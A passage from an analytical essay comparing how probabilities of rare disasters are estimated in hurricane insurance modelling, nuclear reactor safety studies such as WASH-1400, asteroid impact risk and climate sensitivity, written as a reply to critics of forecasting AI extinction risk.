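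If RMS had spread increases of 20% and 35% evenly along the coast and changed nothing else, losses would have risen by an amount between the two. The additional increase probably came from the firm's own further work on where storms would land. Elsner objected to this work because RMS put most of the increase in Florida, while his research suggested that activity would move north toward the Carolinas. In the account Pielke posted, Elsner recalled the facilitator saying there was no time to debate it because people had planes to catch. RMS replied, in Digital Insurance's *RMS Reacts to Charges of Faulty Cat Models*, that it had asked all four scientists to review and approve its documents and that none had challenged the regional rates.

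RMS held a second elicitation in October 2006, this time with seven scientists. It presented them with a range of statistical models, according to Insurance Journal's *Modeler RMS Reaffirms Hurricane Loss Projections Through 2011* (2006). The results were again 40% in the South and 25% to 30% farther north.

### How the outlook fared, and whether the average was any better

The other two major firms, AIR and EQECAT, also introduced short-term outlooks in 2006. Clark, who by then had her own consulting firm, compared all three with actual losses. PropertyCasualty360's *Hurricane Models Overestimate Activity* (2009) reports her firm's finding that the outlooks significantly overestimated total US hurricane losses for the 2006 to 2008 seasons. AIR had cut its increase from 40% to 16% in 2007, while RMS kept its increase at 40%.

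But three seasons are a weak test of a frequency. The chance of no major landfalls in three years is 15% at the old rate of 0.63 a year and 7% at the new rate of 0.90, so even that result would be only about twice as likely under the old rate. Clark's comparison is better evidence that the outlooks were unproven than that the long-run average was right.

Robert Muir-Wood, the chief research officer of RMS, argued that a historical average works well only if the climate is stable and has no phases of higher or lower losses. RMS believed the climate was now in a high phase, so the average would understate the losses insurers would face over the term of the policies they were selling. Boissonnade and colleagues added that every probabilistic risk assessment involves "some degree of subjective judgment". They pointed out that elicitation was standard for earthquakes, though rare in applied meteorology.

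The two sides disagreed about which years to count. An analyst can count every year since 1900, which gives more storms but mixes quiet periods with active ones, or only the years since 1995, which resemble the present but contain few landfalls. RMS was right that using the long record is also a judgment, but its evidence for more major landfalls was weak. By its own account, the greater number of intense Atlantic storms between 1995 and 2003 did not bring more major hurricanes ashore. Major landfalls increased only in 2004 and 2005, and RMS listed whether those two years were an anomaly as an open question.

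Clark's firm answered that the short-term projections were not credible enough for setting prices or solvency standards. In the passage Pielke (2010) quotes, the firm argues that an insurer has to settle on a specific price when the expected loss is highly uncertain. This objection to weak evidence would apply equally to a count of three storms. Ranger and Niehoerster (2013), in *What do we really know about US hurricane risk in 2020*, took a middle position. They expected natural variability to remain the main influence on US hurricane risk over the coming decade, but still wanted a more forward-looking approach.

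### What Florida's regulators require

Florida's legislature created its hurricane commission in 1995 to review the methods insurers use to set residential rates. In their rate filings, insurers must use methods the Commission has found accurate or reliable, without adjusting those methods. The Commission has reviewed only computer simulations, which it calls "the only widely accepted approach" to estimating hurricane losses. Florida insurers no longer normally base hurricane rates on a plain claims history, the sort of grounded number that Narayanan and Kapoor associate with insurance.

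The Commission accepted RMS models under its standards for every year from 2006 to 2009. Each acceptance covers only a specific version of a model, and a firm can offer one version to a regulator and another to its private clients. The acceptances therefore do not show that the Commission accepted the five-year outlook.

The standards adopted in October 2025 require the frequency of simulated storms to reflect a base set of hurricanes from the historical record and to be consistent with the hurricanes recorded on each segment of coast. Modelers must justify any difference. They may adjust the base set for climate change, but they must support the adjustment with current scientific and technical literature and report its effect on landfall frequencies. The average of four scientists' answers alone would not be enough to justify raising the rate of major landfalls by 35% today.

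The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology thus treats the sources differently. For storm frequency, modelers start from the historical count and must give reasons for departing from it. For damage, they must use both claims and engineering analysis, and reviewers also examine expert opinion as part of the support. This is much milder than disregarding an estimate because it rests on judgment, since the Commission approves models that use judgment in every step if the modelers can defend it.

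Regulators see more of how loss estimates are produced than the public does. Modelers must describe their data and assumptions and report how much each changed component alters the estimate of statewide losses. They are allowed to keep some details secret, including the damage percentages for individual building features, and the Commission discusses trade secrets in closed meetings. A homeowner has no practical way to tell how much of their insurance bill is based on storms that happened.

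Deciding whether a modeler's justification is good enough again takes judgment. The Commission does so by majority vote after a separate team of specialists has inspected the model. In November 2025, five of its twelve seats were vacant, including those reserved for experts in meteorology and statistics.

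## How engineers calculate the frequency of a reactor accident

Hurricane modelers in Florida have 75 landfalls to count, but in the early 1970s, engineers who wanted to know how often a nuclear reactor's fuel would overheat and melt had no cases. Commercial reactors had run for less than 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without a core melt, which was only enough to rule out high rates. If cores melted once in 50 reactor-years, the chance of seeing no melt in 200 would be only about 2%. But at a rate of either one in 1,000 or one in a million, a record with no melts would be likely.

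A 1957 US government study estimated the most harm a large reactor accident could do, but experts then did not think anyone could estimate its probability. About 15 years later the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency then responsible for nuclear power, decided to try. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Saul Levine of the agency's staff directed the work, which took three years and cost $3 million. Some officials hoped to prove that reactors were safe by comparing meltdowns with other disasters, according to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a history post by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC took over reactor regulation in 1975 and published the final version that October as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400. Rasmussen's team estimated that a core melt would happen about once in 20,000 reactor-years and thought this was accurate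 to within a factor of five.

### Event trees and fault trees

Engineers had already used fault trees, which break a system failure into combinations of component failures, on satellite reactors and on the plutonium production reactors at Hanford. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* explains that these early users had little data and worried about mishaps nobody had foreseen, so they used the results only to compare designs. Rasmussen's team treated its result as an actual frequency.

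The team combined fault trees with event trees. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a burst pipe, and follows what could happen next. It branches on whether the reactor shuts down, whether the emergency cooling starts, and so on, and some of the branches end in a core melt. The probability at each branch comes from a fault tree, which traces a failure back to its possible causes. If a system fails only when two parts both fail, the analyst joins them with an "and" gate and multiplies their probabilities. If either failure would be enough, the analyst uses an "or" gate and, for small probabilities, adds them.

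Suppose that a plant loses its outside electricity once in ten years on average and then needs at least one of two diesel generators. Each generator fails to start 3 times in 100. If they fail independently, both fail with a probability of 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009, so the plant loses all its power with a frequency of 0.1 × 0.0009 = 0.00009 per year, or 9 times in 100,000 years. An analyst can calculate this from a description of how the plant works, even if nobody has ever seen a plant lose all its power. Sherlock Holmes reasoned about his six busts in a similar way, but he could assume that each was equally likely to hold the jewel, whereas the analyst has to find a failure rate for each generator.

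In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) estimated that a real reactor has perhaps billions of paths from a first fault to a final outcome. Engineers could not calculate them all, so they had to decide which ones mattered, and the calculation would leave out any accident they had failed to imagine.

Engineers describe these methods as "deductive" or "inductive", words that Narayanan and Kapoor use differently. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper on adapting such methods to AI, calls fault trees "deductive" because the reasoning runs backward to causes, and event trees "inductive" because it runs forward to consequences. An event tree can be inductive in this sense even if every number in it is a guess.

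### Where the failure rates came from

*Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975) explains the study's inputs. The study team collected failure rates for pumps, valves, switches and other equipment from the US military, NASA, general industry and nuclear plants. For each type of component, they plotted the values and chose a range that covered about 90% of them. People with experience of reliability work and nuclear plants decided how much weight to give each value.

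They then rounded both ends of the range to 1 or 3 times a power of ten and fitted a log-normal curve, which is a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies by ten. For a diesel generator failing to start, the range was 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and the 0.03 in the example above is roughly its midpoint on that scale. If both generators have the same unknown failure rate, the tenfold range for one generator becomes a hundredfold range for the probability that both fail, which could be from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

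The team accepted such wide ranges because it wanted the final risk only to the nearest power of ten. It also had little choice, because nuclear plant operators had kept records with hardly any thought for statistics. To check its ranges, the team examined about 700 failures and anomalies that operators had reported in 1972. It kept the 303 that concerned safety equipment at the 17 plants that had operated all year, and divided the number of failures of each component type by the total hours those components had been in service. If each of the 17 plants had 20 pumps and there were 10 pump failures in total, the rate would be 10 / (17 × 20 × 8,760), or about 3 failures per million pump-hours. The team had to estimate the average number of components per plant, so even the rates it calculated from recorded failures were approximate.

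Reactors had less than 200 years of combined service when the study was done, according to a later NRC account, so the team estimated the frequency of pipe breaks mainly from records of oil and gas pipelines, adjusted for length. Lewis and colleagues thought that borrowing records from other industries was the best anyone could have done. But they pointed out that it takes engineering judgment to decide whether a component's ordinary service record applies to the extreme conditions of a reactor accident.

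The team also needed error rates for the people running the plant, such as the chance that an operator turns the wrong switch. It considered their stress, training, written instructions and controls, and whether a second person would check the action. The appendix includes a curve relating performance to stress, which the team labelled "hypothetical". There were no records of operators facing a core melt from which to draw it.

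### Failures with a shared cause

Multiplying 0.03 by 0.03 is correct only if the two generators fail independently. If 5% of generator failures come from something that disables both, such as dirty fuel in a shared tank, the probability that both fail rises from 0.0009 to about 0.0023. Plants have few records of double failures, so an analyst may have to guess the 5%, even though it accounts for most of the new figure.

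The Reactor Safety Study handled shared causes with a method called the square-root bounding model. In principle, an analyst can list several models of a system, calculate the failure probability under each, and average the results according to how strongly experienced people believe in each model:

P = Σ P(M) × Q(M)

P(M) is the failure probability if model M is right, and Q(M) is the degree of belief that it is right. Lewis and colleagues did not object up to this point, although Q(M) is explicitly a judgment. But Rasmussen's team could not list all the possible models, so it used only an optimistic one and a pessimistic one. It assumed that belief followed a log-normal curve, with the two models' results evenly on either side of the median, and took the geometric mean of the results (the square root of their product).

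The method gave a strange result for three neighboring control rods, which have to slide into a reactor's core to shut it down. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. In the optimistic model the rods fail independently, so the probability that all three fail is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion. In the pessimistic model, when one rod fails, the other two also fail one time in a hundred, which gives 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. The method took the geometric mean of the two, which is 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

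Lewis and colleagues wrote that the degree of arbitrariness "boggles the mind". The optimistic figure was absurdly low, and nobody had a reason to think that the truth lay halfway between the two results on a logarithmic scale. If the team had assumed an ordinary bell curve, it would have taken the plain average, 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times higher than the study's figure but comes from the same rod data and the same two models. The reviewers were less concerned about the log-normal curve elsewhere in the study. They thought that fitting it to equipment records was unlikely to cause an error of more than a factor of two or three.

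They preferred a later analysis of shutdown failures and also cited a count by the NRC's staff. The staff counted one failure in 659 reactor-years, at a US-designed reactor in Germany where operators found during a test that the shutdown system did not work. That is a rate of 0.0015 a year. If plants test the system monthly, a fault goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the system would fail about 6 of every 100,000 times it was needed. This is four to five times the study's estimate. A single case is weak evidence, and the staff had to decide that a fault found in a test counted as a failure, but the figure was based on an actual event.

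A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 gave the team a real example of a shared cause when it disabled several supposedly independent safety systems at once. The team afterwards calculated a chance of about 1 in 300 that such a fire would have led to a core melt. Part of this calculation concerned four relief valves that had stopped working after five and a half hours because frequent use had emptied their shared air supply. The team instead assumed that the valves were equally likely to fail at any moment, which gave a 63% chance of failure before that time. The reviewers compared this to predicting that a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has about a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next one.

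### What the Lewis review and the regulator objected to

The NRC had set up the review in July 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis, and included both critics and defenders of the study. The reviewers concluded that the method was sound but that they could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. The study's team had probably treated shared causes of failure too optimistically, but it had also used cautious regulatory assumptions and given operators no credit for improvising during an accident. The reviewers were sure, however, that the error bounds were "greatly understated". Lewis repeated this distinction on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*.

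They held this view partly because the team had examined only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 100, without adding any uncertainty for the differences among them. One of the two had an automatic pump trip that many other reactors lacked, and it made a certain kind of core melt ten times less likely.

The reviewers defended judgment in principle. They called the use of subjective probabilities "necessary and appropriate", since the team could not have reached any numerical conclusion without them. They gave the example of horse racing, where the final odds reflect the opinions of experienced people and match the results remarkably well over the long run. They also observed that specialists had judged single steps of a kind they knew, and that nobody on the team had given a subjective probability for a core melt as a whole. In the tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor criticize,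 by contrast, forecasters gave a probability for the final outcome.

The reviewers trusted subjective probabilities less where nobody had any experience at all, as with the bursting of a reactor's pressure vessel. They thought such estimates could be badly wrong, and they wanted the team to identify them and treat any result that depended on them with extra caution. This comes close to keeping judgment estimates separate, but the reviewers singled out these ones because there was no experience behind them.

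Rae and Alexander (2017) made a similar distinction in *Forecasts or fortune-telling* after reviewing research on expert forecasts from several fields. They found it plausible that expert judgment of accident risk deserves special weight, but only for local causes that people understand well. An engineer's opinion about a valve would meet that condition more easily than an opinion about a whole plant.

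The reviewers' recommendations were not entirely consistent. In one place they recommended using the method in regulation only for systems with adequate data, which seems to leave no room for judgment. In another they accepted either adequate data or enough expertise to supply "credible subjective probabilities". Where knowledge was poor, they generally preferred upper and lower limits to a single number.

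The reviewers also found it "quite annoying" that readers often could not tell which numbers in the study were subjective, which came from experiments and which came from models. This criticism applies less to the appendix on failure data, which prints many of the chosen ranges next to the values from industry and nuclear plants so that readers can judge them. The reviewers complained that it was very hard to follow any one calculation through the report, and that the executive summary, which most people read instead, did not make the uncertainty clear enough.

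In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of that summary. WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, quotes the Commission's conclusion that it "does not regard as reliable" the study's numerical estimate of the overall risk. The NRC kept the method and still expected its staff to use parts of the study where the data and techniques were good enough. Like the reviewers, it objected to a number stated more precisely than its inputs could support, whether those inputs were counts, calculations or opinions. The NRC later described its work as combining calculated probabilities with qualitative engineering judgment.

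Researchers in the nuclear industry thought the reviewers had been too harsh. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981) cites a report in which the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, concluded that the error bounds were perhaps too narrow but not necessarily "greatly" so. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* also defended the study, though it conceded more. It argued that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high, but that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

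Science Applications had by then been involved in a larger disagreement, over a liquefied natural gas terminal proposed for Oxnard, California. In the mid-1970s it assessed the terminal for the gas company and found a very low risk. Consultants hired by the city used parts of the same work and calculated about 5.7 expected deaths a year, some 380 times as many as Science Applications had. Lathrop (1980), in *The Role of Risk Assessment in Facility Siting*, reports that neither figure had as much political effect as the city's worst-case scenarios. In those scenarios, which had no probabilities attached, a cloud of flammable gas covered up to 70,000 people. In 1977 California's legislature passed a law that excluded the site, although Lathrop notes that it might have done so anyway.

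### One record and two priors

The Reactor Safety Study noted that its ranges could serve as priors in Bayes' rule, which an analyst could then revise with a plant's own record. For rare failures this works better than a plain count, which can give a rate no engineer would believe. If a component has run for 3,000 years in total without failing, the count gives a rate of zero.

Analysts often describe such a prior with a gamma distribution, which has two settings. The shape, a, acts like a number of failures already seen, and b acts like the number of years it took to see them. The average rate is a/b. If the new record contains n failures in T years, the revised average is

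(a + n) / (b + T)

Suppose two analysts expect an average of 0.001 failures a year. The first uses a prior worth 2,000 years of experience, with a shape of 2. The second is less certain and uses a prior worth 500 years, with a shape of 0.5. Both then receive the same record of 3,000 years with no failures. The first analyst's estimate becomes 2 / 5,000 = 0.0004 failures a year, nearly three times the second's, which is 0.5 / 3,500, or about 0.00014.

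A longer record does not bring the two analysts' estimates together if there are still no failures. After 30,000 years without one, the first analyst's rate is 0.00006 and the second's is 0.000016, so the ratio has grown to almost four. If there had been 10 failures in those 30,000 years, the rates would have been 0.00038 and 0.00034, only 9% apart. The prior matters less as the number of failures grows. Bailey's insurance bureau could therefore correct a bad guess about bakeries from their claims, while a reactor operator may run a pipe for decades without learning whose prior was better. In that case the final estimate depends largely on judgment, even though the calculation includes thousands of years of real service.

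### Pipe breaks and the expert panel

In the 1980s the NRC updated the Reactor Safety Study with an assessment of five plants, and used panels of experts to estimate many of the uncertain quantities. It turned to experts again when it wanted to revise the rule that plants must have enough emergency cooling to survive a pipe break up to a certain size. The NRC wanted to base that size on risk, so it needed to know how often breaks of each size occur. *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (Tregoning, Abramson and Scott, 2008) reports the experts' estimates.

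Engineers could not estimate the frequency of the largest pipe breaks from service records alone because such breaks are so rare. Future leaks may also have different causes from past ones. One type of corrosion cracking damaged reactor pipes in the early 1980s, and another type did later. The alternative was a fracture model, which calculates how a crack grows until the pipe breaks. The model requires assumptions about the first cracks, the stresses on the metal, the water chemistry and the chance that an inspector finds the damage in time. Errors in these assumptions can change a very small probability enormously.

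The NRC asked a panel of specialists to use both service records and fracture calculations. These supplied reference frequencies for particular cases, and the panelists gave multipliers for how much more or less often other pipes would break. For example, an expert might estimate that a larger pipe of the same steel breaks a tenth as often. The published frequencies therefore combine counts, models and expert judgment, and the final number alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

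The panelists broadly agreed about what makes pipes fail, but their numbers varied much more, and someone then had to combine them. Suppose three experts estimate that a pipe breaks once in 10 million years, once in a million years and once in 10,000 years. The geometric mean is about 2 breaks per million years. The ordinary average is about 34, or about 16 times as high, because the most pessimistic estimate dominates it. Rae and Alexander found no evidence that complicated ways of processing expert judgments work better than simple ones, but that doesn't help choose between these two methods, since both are simple.

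Tregoning and colleagues found that the choice of averaging method affected their results more than anything else they tested. They used the geometric mean, which stayed close to the middle of the panel's estimates, and reported that ordinary averaging gave significantly higher frequencies. They did not recommend one set of frequencies for every purpose. Regulators could therefore see from the pipe report that part of the answer came from the averaging. Rasmussen's team had been less open about the control rods, where a geometric mean had also determined the result.

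In December 2004, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended revising the draft before the public saw it, in *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2004). The NRC asked for public comments ten months later, in its *Notice of Availability of Draft Report for Comment* (2005). It had chosen to use expert opinion in setting a safety rule, and it had that opinion reviewed much as it would a calculation.

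### Calculated core melts and the observed record

Lewis and colleagues made an early comparison of the study's calculated frequency of core melts with experience. Reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years without a melt, which set an upper limit on the frequency, and the study's figure was less than a hundred times below that limit. Some of them found this reassuring. They thought that if the study's team had missed a very common type of accident, warning signs should already have appeared, so overlooked accidents might multiply the risk by a small factor but not by ten or more. Frank von Hippel, one of the reviewers, doubted that anyone could be so confident about a system as complex as a nuclear plant.

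In March 1979, six months after the review and two months after the NRC's statement, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. If the study's rate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years had been right, the chance of at least one melt in the 659 reactor-years that the NRC's staff had counted would have been about 3%. The chance would have been 15% at the top of the study's error range, where the rate was five times higher. It would have been well under 1% if the true rate had been 12 times lower than the estimate, as Science Applications thought most likely.

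One accident is too few to measure a rate, and a count that stops just after an accident tends to overstate it. Still, the core melt fits the upper part of the study's range better than the lower part, and it gives some support to the reviewers' view that the range should have been wider.

The study did better at identifying which accidents mattered. Rasmussen's team had concluded that small leaks, operating disturbances and human errors contributed much of the risk, while regulators were more concerned with the sudden break of a large pipe. Lewis and colleagues complained in 1978 that the NRC's research and regulation still did not adequately reflect this finding. At Three Mile Island, a routine disturbance led to a small leak through a valve that stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling.

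## Asteroid impacts and climate change

The accident at Three Mile Island gave engineers one core melt to compare with their calculations. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, yet Narayanan and Kapoor exempt asteroid risk from their objection because that risk involves a "purely physical system". Physics also determines how much the Earth warms when people add carbon dioxide to the air, so climate change is a second test of that exemption.

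### Counting asteroids and extending the count

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people have observed thousands of small impacts, and that a known relation between size and frequency gives the rate of large ones. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, similarly group asteroid estimates with extrapolations from historical frequency.

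The relation is roughly a power law, which means that each doubling of diameter makes impacts rarer by about the same factor:

f(D) = f₀ × (D/D₀)^(−b)

Here f(D) is the yearly frequency of impacts by objects at least as wide as D, f₀ is the frequency at a reference size D₀, and b sets how quickly impacts become rarer as size increases. In a study for NASA, *Report of the Near-Earth Object Science Definition Team*, Stokes, Barbee and colleagues (2017) estimated that objects at least 50 meters wide arrive about once in 1,000 years and those over 1 kilometer about once in 500,000. Impacts therefore become 500 times rarer when the diameter increases 20-fold, so b is about 2.1 and each doubling of the diameter cuts the frequency by a factor of 4.2. The 50-meter rate and b are enough to calculate the 1-kilometer rate, and to estimate that objects at least 3 kilometers wide arrive about once in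 5 million years.

A single power law only approximates how the number of near-Earth objects varies with size. The same team estimated that about half a million are wider than 50 meters, 25,000 are wider than 140 meters and 934 are wider than 1 kilometer. A power law through the first and last of these counts would give about 58,000 objects wider than 140 meters, more than twice the team's estimate.

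Astronomers therefore do not rely on small impacts alone. In the early 1990s they used craters on the Moon, which record about 3 billion years of impacts. *The Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, 1993) took its frequencies from a smooth curve fitted to those craters. At the time, astronomers had cataloged only 163 asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit, and had found less than a tenth of those about 1 kilometer across. Telescope surveys have since found most of the large ones, so the modern estimate for that size is close to a count.

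For smaller asteroids, researchers have to estimate how many the telescopes missed, then calculate from the orbits how often one would hit the Earth. In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) took 5 million simulated asteroids from a published population model and used NASA's orbit software to follow them for 150 years. Three hit the Earth, so the yearly chance for one asteroid was 3 / (5,000,000 × 150), or 4 in a billion.

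To turn this into a frequency for the whole population, the team needed the number of asteroids over 140 meters. Astronomers had discovered 10,502 by mid-2023. Three published studies estimated the share already found at 38%, 47% and 55%, so the team divided by a rough average of 46% and got 22,800. Multiplying by each asteroid's annual impact probability of 4 in a billion gives about 9 impacts in 100,000 years. One fewer simulated hit would have given 6, and one more would have given 12. Two other recent studies found 4.

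Nugent and colleagues also list estimates for this size going back to 1958, which range from about 1 to 50 impacts in 100,000 years. They consider the recent figures broadly similar to the early ones. Estimates for larger asteroids agree better. An earlier study found that an asteroid at least as large as Apophis passes as close to the Earth as Apophis will in 2029 about once in 7,500 years. *Apophis source population and Earth encounter frequency of Apophis-like bodies* (2026) gives once in 4,620 years, plus or minus 720. The asteroid counts and collision probabilities behind these figures imply an impact about once in 200,000 years for the earlier study and once in 160,000 years for the 2026 paper.

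The record is weakest for much smaller objects. *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors* (2025) uses 1,202 meteoroids that cameras recorded as fireballs, but the model stops at about half a meter. Objects around 10 meters wide are hard to observe, though some could cause dangerous explosions in the atmosphere. This gap hardly affects estimates of the risk of a global catastrophe. *Hazard of Cosmic Impacts*, a chapter of a survey plan that NASA commissioned in the early 1990s, already described the population estimates for asteroids large enough to threaten the whole world as reliable to within a factor of two.

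### How large an asteroid would cause a global catastrophe

Estimating the probability of a catastrophe from the frequency of impacts requires deciding how large an asteroid has to be to cause one. Clark Chapman and David Morrison proposed an influential threshold of 1.5 kilometers in diameter in a 1994 paper. They defined a global catastrophe as an impact that kills more than a quarter of the world's population.

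Morrison and two colleagues explain the reasoning behind a similar figure, starting with the energy of the impact in megatons of TNT. At 100,000 megatons, an impact would throw up enough fine dust to affect the climate about as much as a great volcanic eruption such as Tambora in 1815, and crops would fail across at least one region. At a million megatons, the energy of a stony asteroid about 2 kilometers wide, less than 1% of sunlight would get through the dust and the whole world would freeze. The atmospheric scientists who did these calculations called the range between the two a gray area. Morrison and colleagues chose 500,000 megatons, near the upper end of that range.

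They warned that this threshold was uncertain by at least a factor of ten in either direction, so it might be anywhere from 50,000 to 5 million megatons. Because energy grows with the cube of an asteroid's width, the corresponding range of widths is narrower, from just under 1 kilometer to just under 4.

Physics can roughly relate the dust to the temperature, but it can't be used to determine how many people would die. The authors expected mass starvation because few countries store a year's supply of food, and thought that economies and governments might then collapse. But they did not know how strongly these effects would reinforce one another, and they found it very difficult to estimate how well society would withstand them. For their calculation they adopted a figure of 1.5 billion deaths, which followed from their definition of a catastrophe rather than from a model of famine.

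In a footnote to their 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that data from nuclear weapons tests and "a few physics-informed assumptions" are enough to calculate what would darken the skies and bring down global agriculture. Even if they are right, the calculation gives only the probability of a failed harvest. Whether a failed harvest kills a tenth of humanity or half of it depends on grain stocks, trade and governments, which are not purely physical.

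Morrison and colleagues thought that an impact near their threshold would probably destabilize civilization without threatening the human species. They put the chance of a large comet causing human extinction at less than 1 in 100 million a year, a figure about 200 times smaller than their estimate for a global catastrophe. Baum (2022), in *Assessing natural global catastrophic risks*, finds flaws in the argument that natural catastrophes must be a negligible danger because none has yet wiped people out.

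The 2017 NASA team had much better computers than Morrison and his colleagues, and it simulated nearly 60 million impacts. For each one, it randomly drew the asteroid's density, strength, speed and entry angle and calculated how the object would break up in the atmosphere. To find how far the blast would reach, it used nuclear-test data for explosions of up to 5 megatons and detailed simulations for those above 250 megatons. It then counted the people living inside the damaged area.

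For global effects, which begin at about 40,000 megatons, the team had no comparable model. It used a table of assumed casualty rates from a 2003 report instead. Some of its rows are:

| Impact energy (megatons) | Lowest share of world population | Middle share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 600,000 | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| 10,000,000 | 40% | 60% | 80% |
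| 80,000,000 | 70% | 90% | 100% |

For each large impact, the computer picked a share between the lowest and highest values, with values near the middle most likely. The regular steps of ten percentage points suggest that people chose these numbers. Mathias, a member of the 2017 team, confirmed this with Wheeler and other colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center in *Sensitivity to Uncertainty in Asteroid Risk Assessment (Global Effects)* (2019). They described the global-effects model as "completely based on assumptions and not tied to specific physics" and attributed it to expert opinion.

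Better data would be hard to get. Nugent and colleagues explain that researchers have to rely on old craters, volcanic eruptions and nuclear tests. They quote the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon's hope that "no large-scale terrestrial experiments occur" to correct the theory.

### How much the threshold changes the risk

The assumed table of round numbers determines about 98% of the final result. The 2017 simulations gave a long-run average of about 2,500 casualties a year, before any reduction for asteroids already found. Of these, 2,435 came from global effects, which depend on the table, 47 from blast and heat, and 3 from tsunamis. The NASA team's careful modeling of how asteroids break up and how far blasts travel therefore produced only about 2% of the total. Mathias and colleagues tested different versions of the table and found that the energy at which global effects begin matters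 most.

The earlier estimate also depended mainly on the threshold. Morrison and colleagues calculated that a person's lifetime risk of dying from an impact was about 1 in 20,000, with a range of 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000 across their thresholds. That is a 20-fold spread, whereas the number of large asteroids was uncertain by a factor of about two. The threshold matters this much because the highest one requires an asteroid four times as wide as the lowest, and under the power law, impacts by asteroids four times as wide are about 18 times rarer.

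The 1993 figures imply about 3,000 deaths a year (1.5 billion deaths every 500,000 years), which is close to the 2017 result. The match is weak evidence that either is right, because in both cases experts assumed how many people a global catastrophe would kill.

Later papers have used other thresholds. Chapman's paper for the OECD, *How a Near-Earth Object Impact Might Affect Society* (2003), took a 3-kilometer asteroid as the case that could send civilization into a new Dark Age. According to an objection appended to the National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), the best estimate of the threshold is also 3 kilometers, and the report's figure of 91 deaths a year is based on a much lower one. Raising the threshold from 1.5 to 3 kilometers cuts the estimated probability of a catastrophe to about a quarter.

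In *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold*, Baum (2018) argued that, without robust data, analysts should consider a wide range of human consequences and governments should err on the side of caution. He proposed treating 100 meters as the asteroid size at which global environmental effects begin. This threshold is a cautious policy choice rather than a best estimate, but impacts of that size are more than 100 times as frequent as those of 1-kilometer asteroids.

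The measured frequencies limit this disagreement. Even if every asteroid over 140 meters ended civilization, which nobody believes, the chance would be less than 1 in 10,000 a year on the frequency that Nugent and colleagues calculated. No opinion about famine or government could raise it further without including smaller asteroids. Forecasters of AI extinction have no measured quantity that limits their answers. This limit seems a better defense of the asteroid exemption than the claim that the whole system is physical.

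Astronomers can also reduce the risk by finding asteroids, since they can calculate whether a known object will hit the Earth. Stokes and colleagues expected surveys to reduce average casualties from 2,500 a year to about 180 by 2023. The reduction comes from observation, but about 95% of the remaining figure still depends on the casualty table.

The NASA team did not discount the 95% figure for being a judgment. It printed the table and listed the casualties from each hazard separately, so a careful reader can tell them apart. It then added them together, valued the remaining risk at about $757 million a year, and compared it with searches that would cost between $750 million and $2 billion. Boslough (2019) notes that the costs in such a comparison are fairly easy to estimate, while the losses are much harder. However, the team based its search goal on the risk from asteroids under 1 kilometer,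 where blast damage matters more. Narayanan and Kapoor could also answer that a telescope costs money but doesn't restrict anyone's freedom.

### How the Charney panel reached its range for warming

According to the objection in the National Academies report, the figure of 91 deaths also implicitly assumes a climate that reacts strongly to disturbance, or a death rate that depends strongly on the climate. Climate scientists have spent decades trying to measure how strongly the climate reacts. Their standard measure is climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in the Earth's average temperature if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles.

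In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would eventually warm the planet by 3°C, plus or minus 1.5°C. The panel had results from only two groups of climate modelers, under Syukuro Manabe and James Hansen. The more realistic of their simulations gave between 2°C and 3.5°C.

The panel then widened the range by judgment. It subtracted half a degree at the lower end because it had found no evidence of any process that would cancel much of the warming. It added a full degree at the upper end because the models might have misrepresented clouds at high latitudes. The resulting range was 1.5°C to 4.5°C, with half of its width from the models and half from the panel's margins.

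The panel explained both adjustments in its report, but the short form "3°C ± 1.5°C" looks like a measurement with an error bar. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, still gave the same range, 1.5°C to 4.5°C, in 2013.

### Three lines of evidence and a choice of prior

In 2020 Steven Sherwood and 24 other scientists published a narrower range, calculated from three lines of evidence. They studied the physical processes that strengthen or weaken warming, such as changes in clouds, water vapor and snow. They compared the warming since the nineteenth century with the greenhouse gases and other pollution that people had released. They also examined past climates, including the last ice age and a warm period about 3 million years ago.

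None of these is purely a frequency, a model or a judgment. For example, the last ice age is an observed case, but scientists have to reconstruct its temperature from indirect traces, use physics to work out what caused the cooling, and judge how far a cold world resembles a warming one.

The scientists combined the evidence with Bayes' rule:

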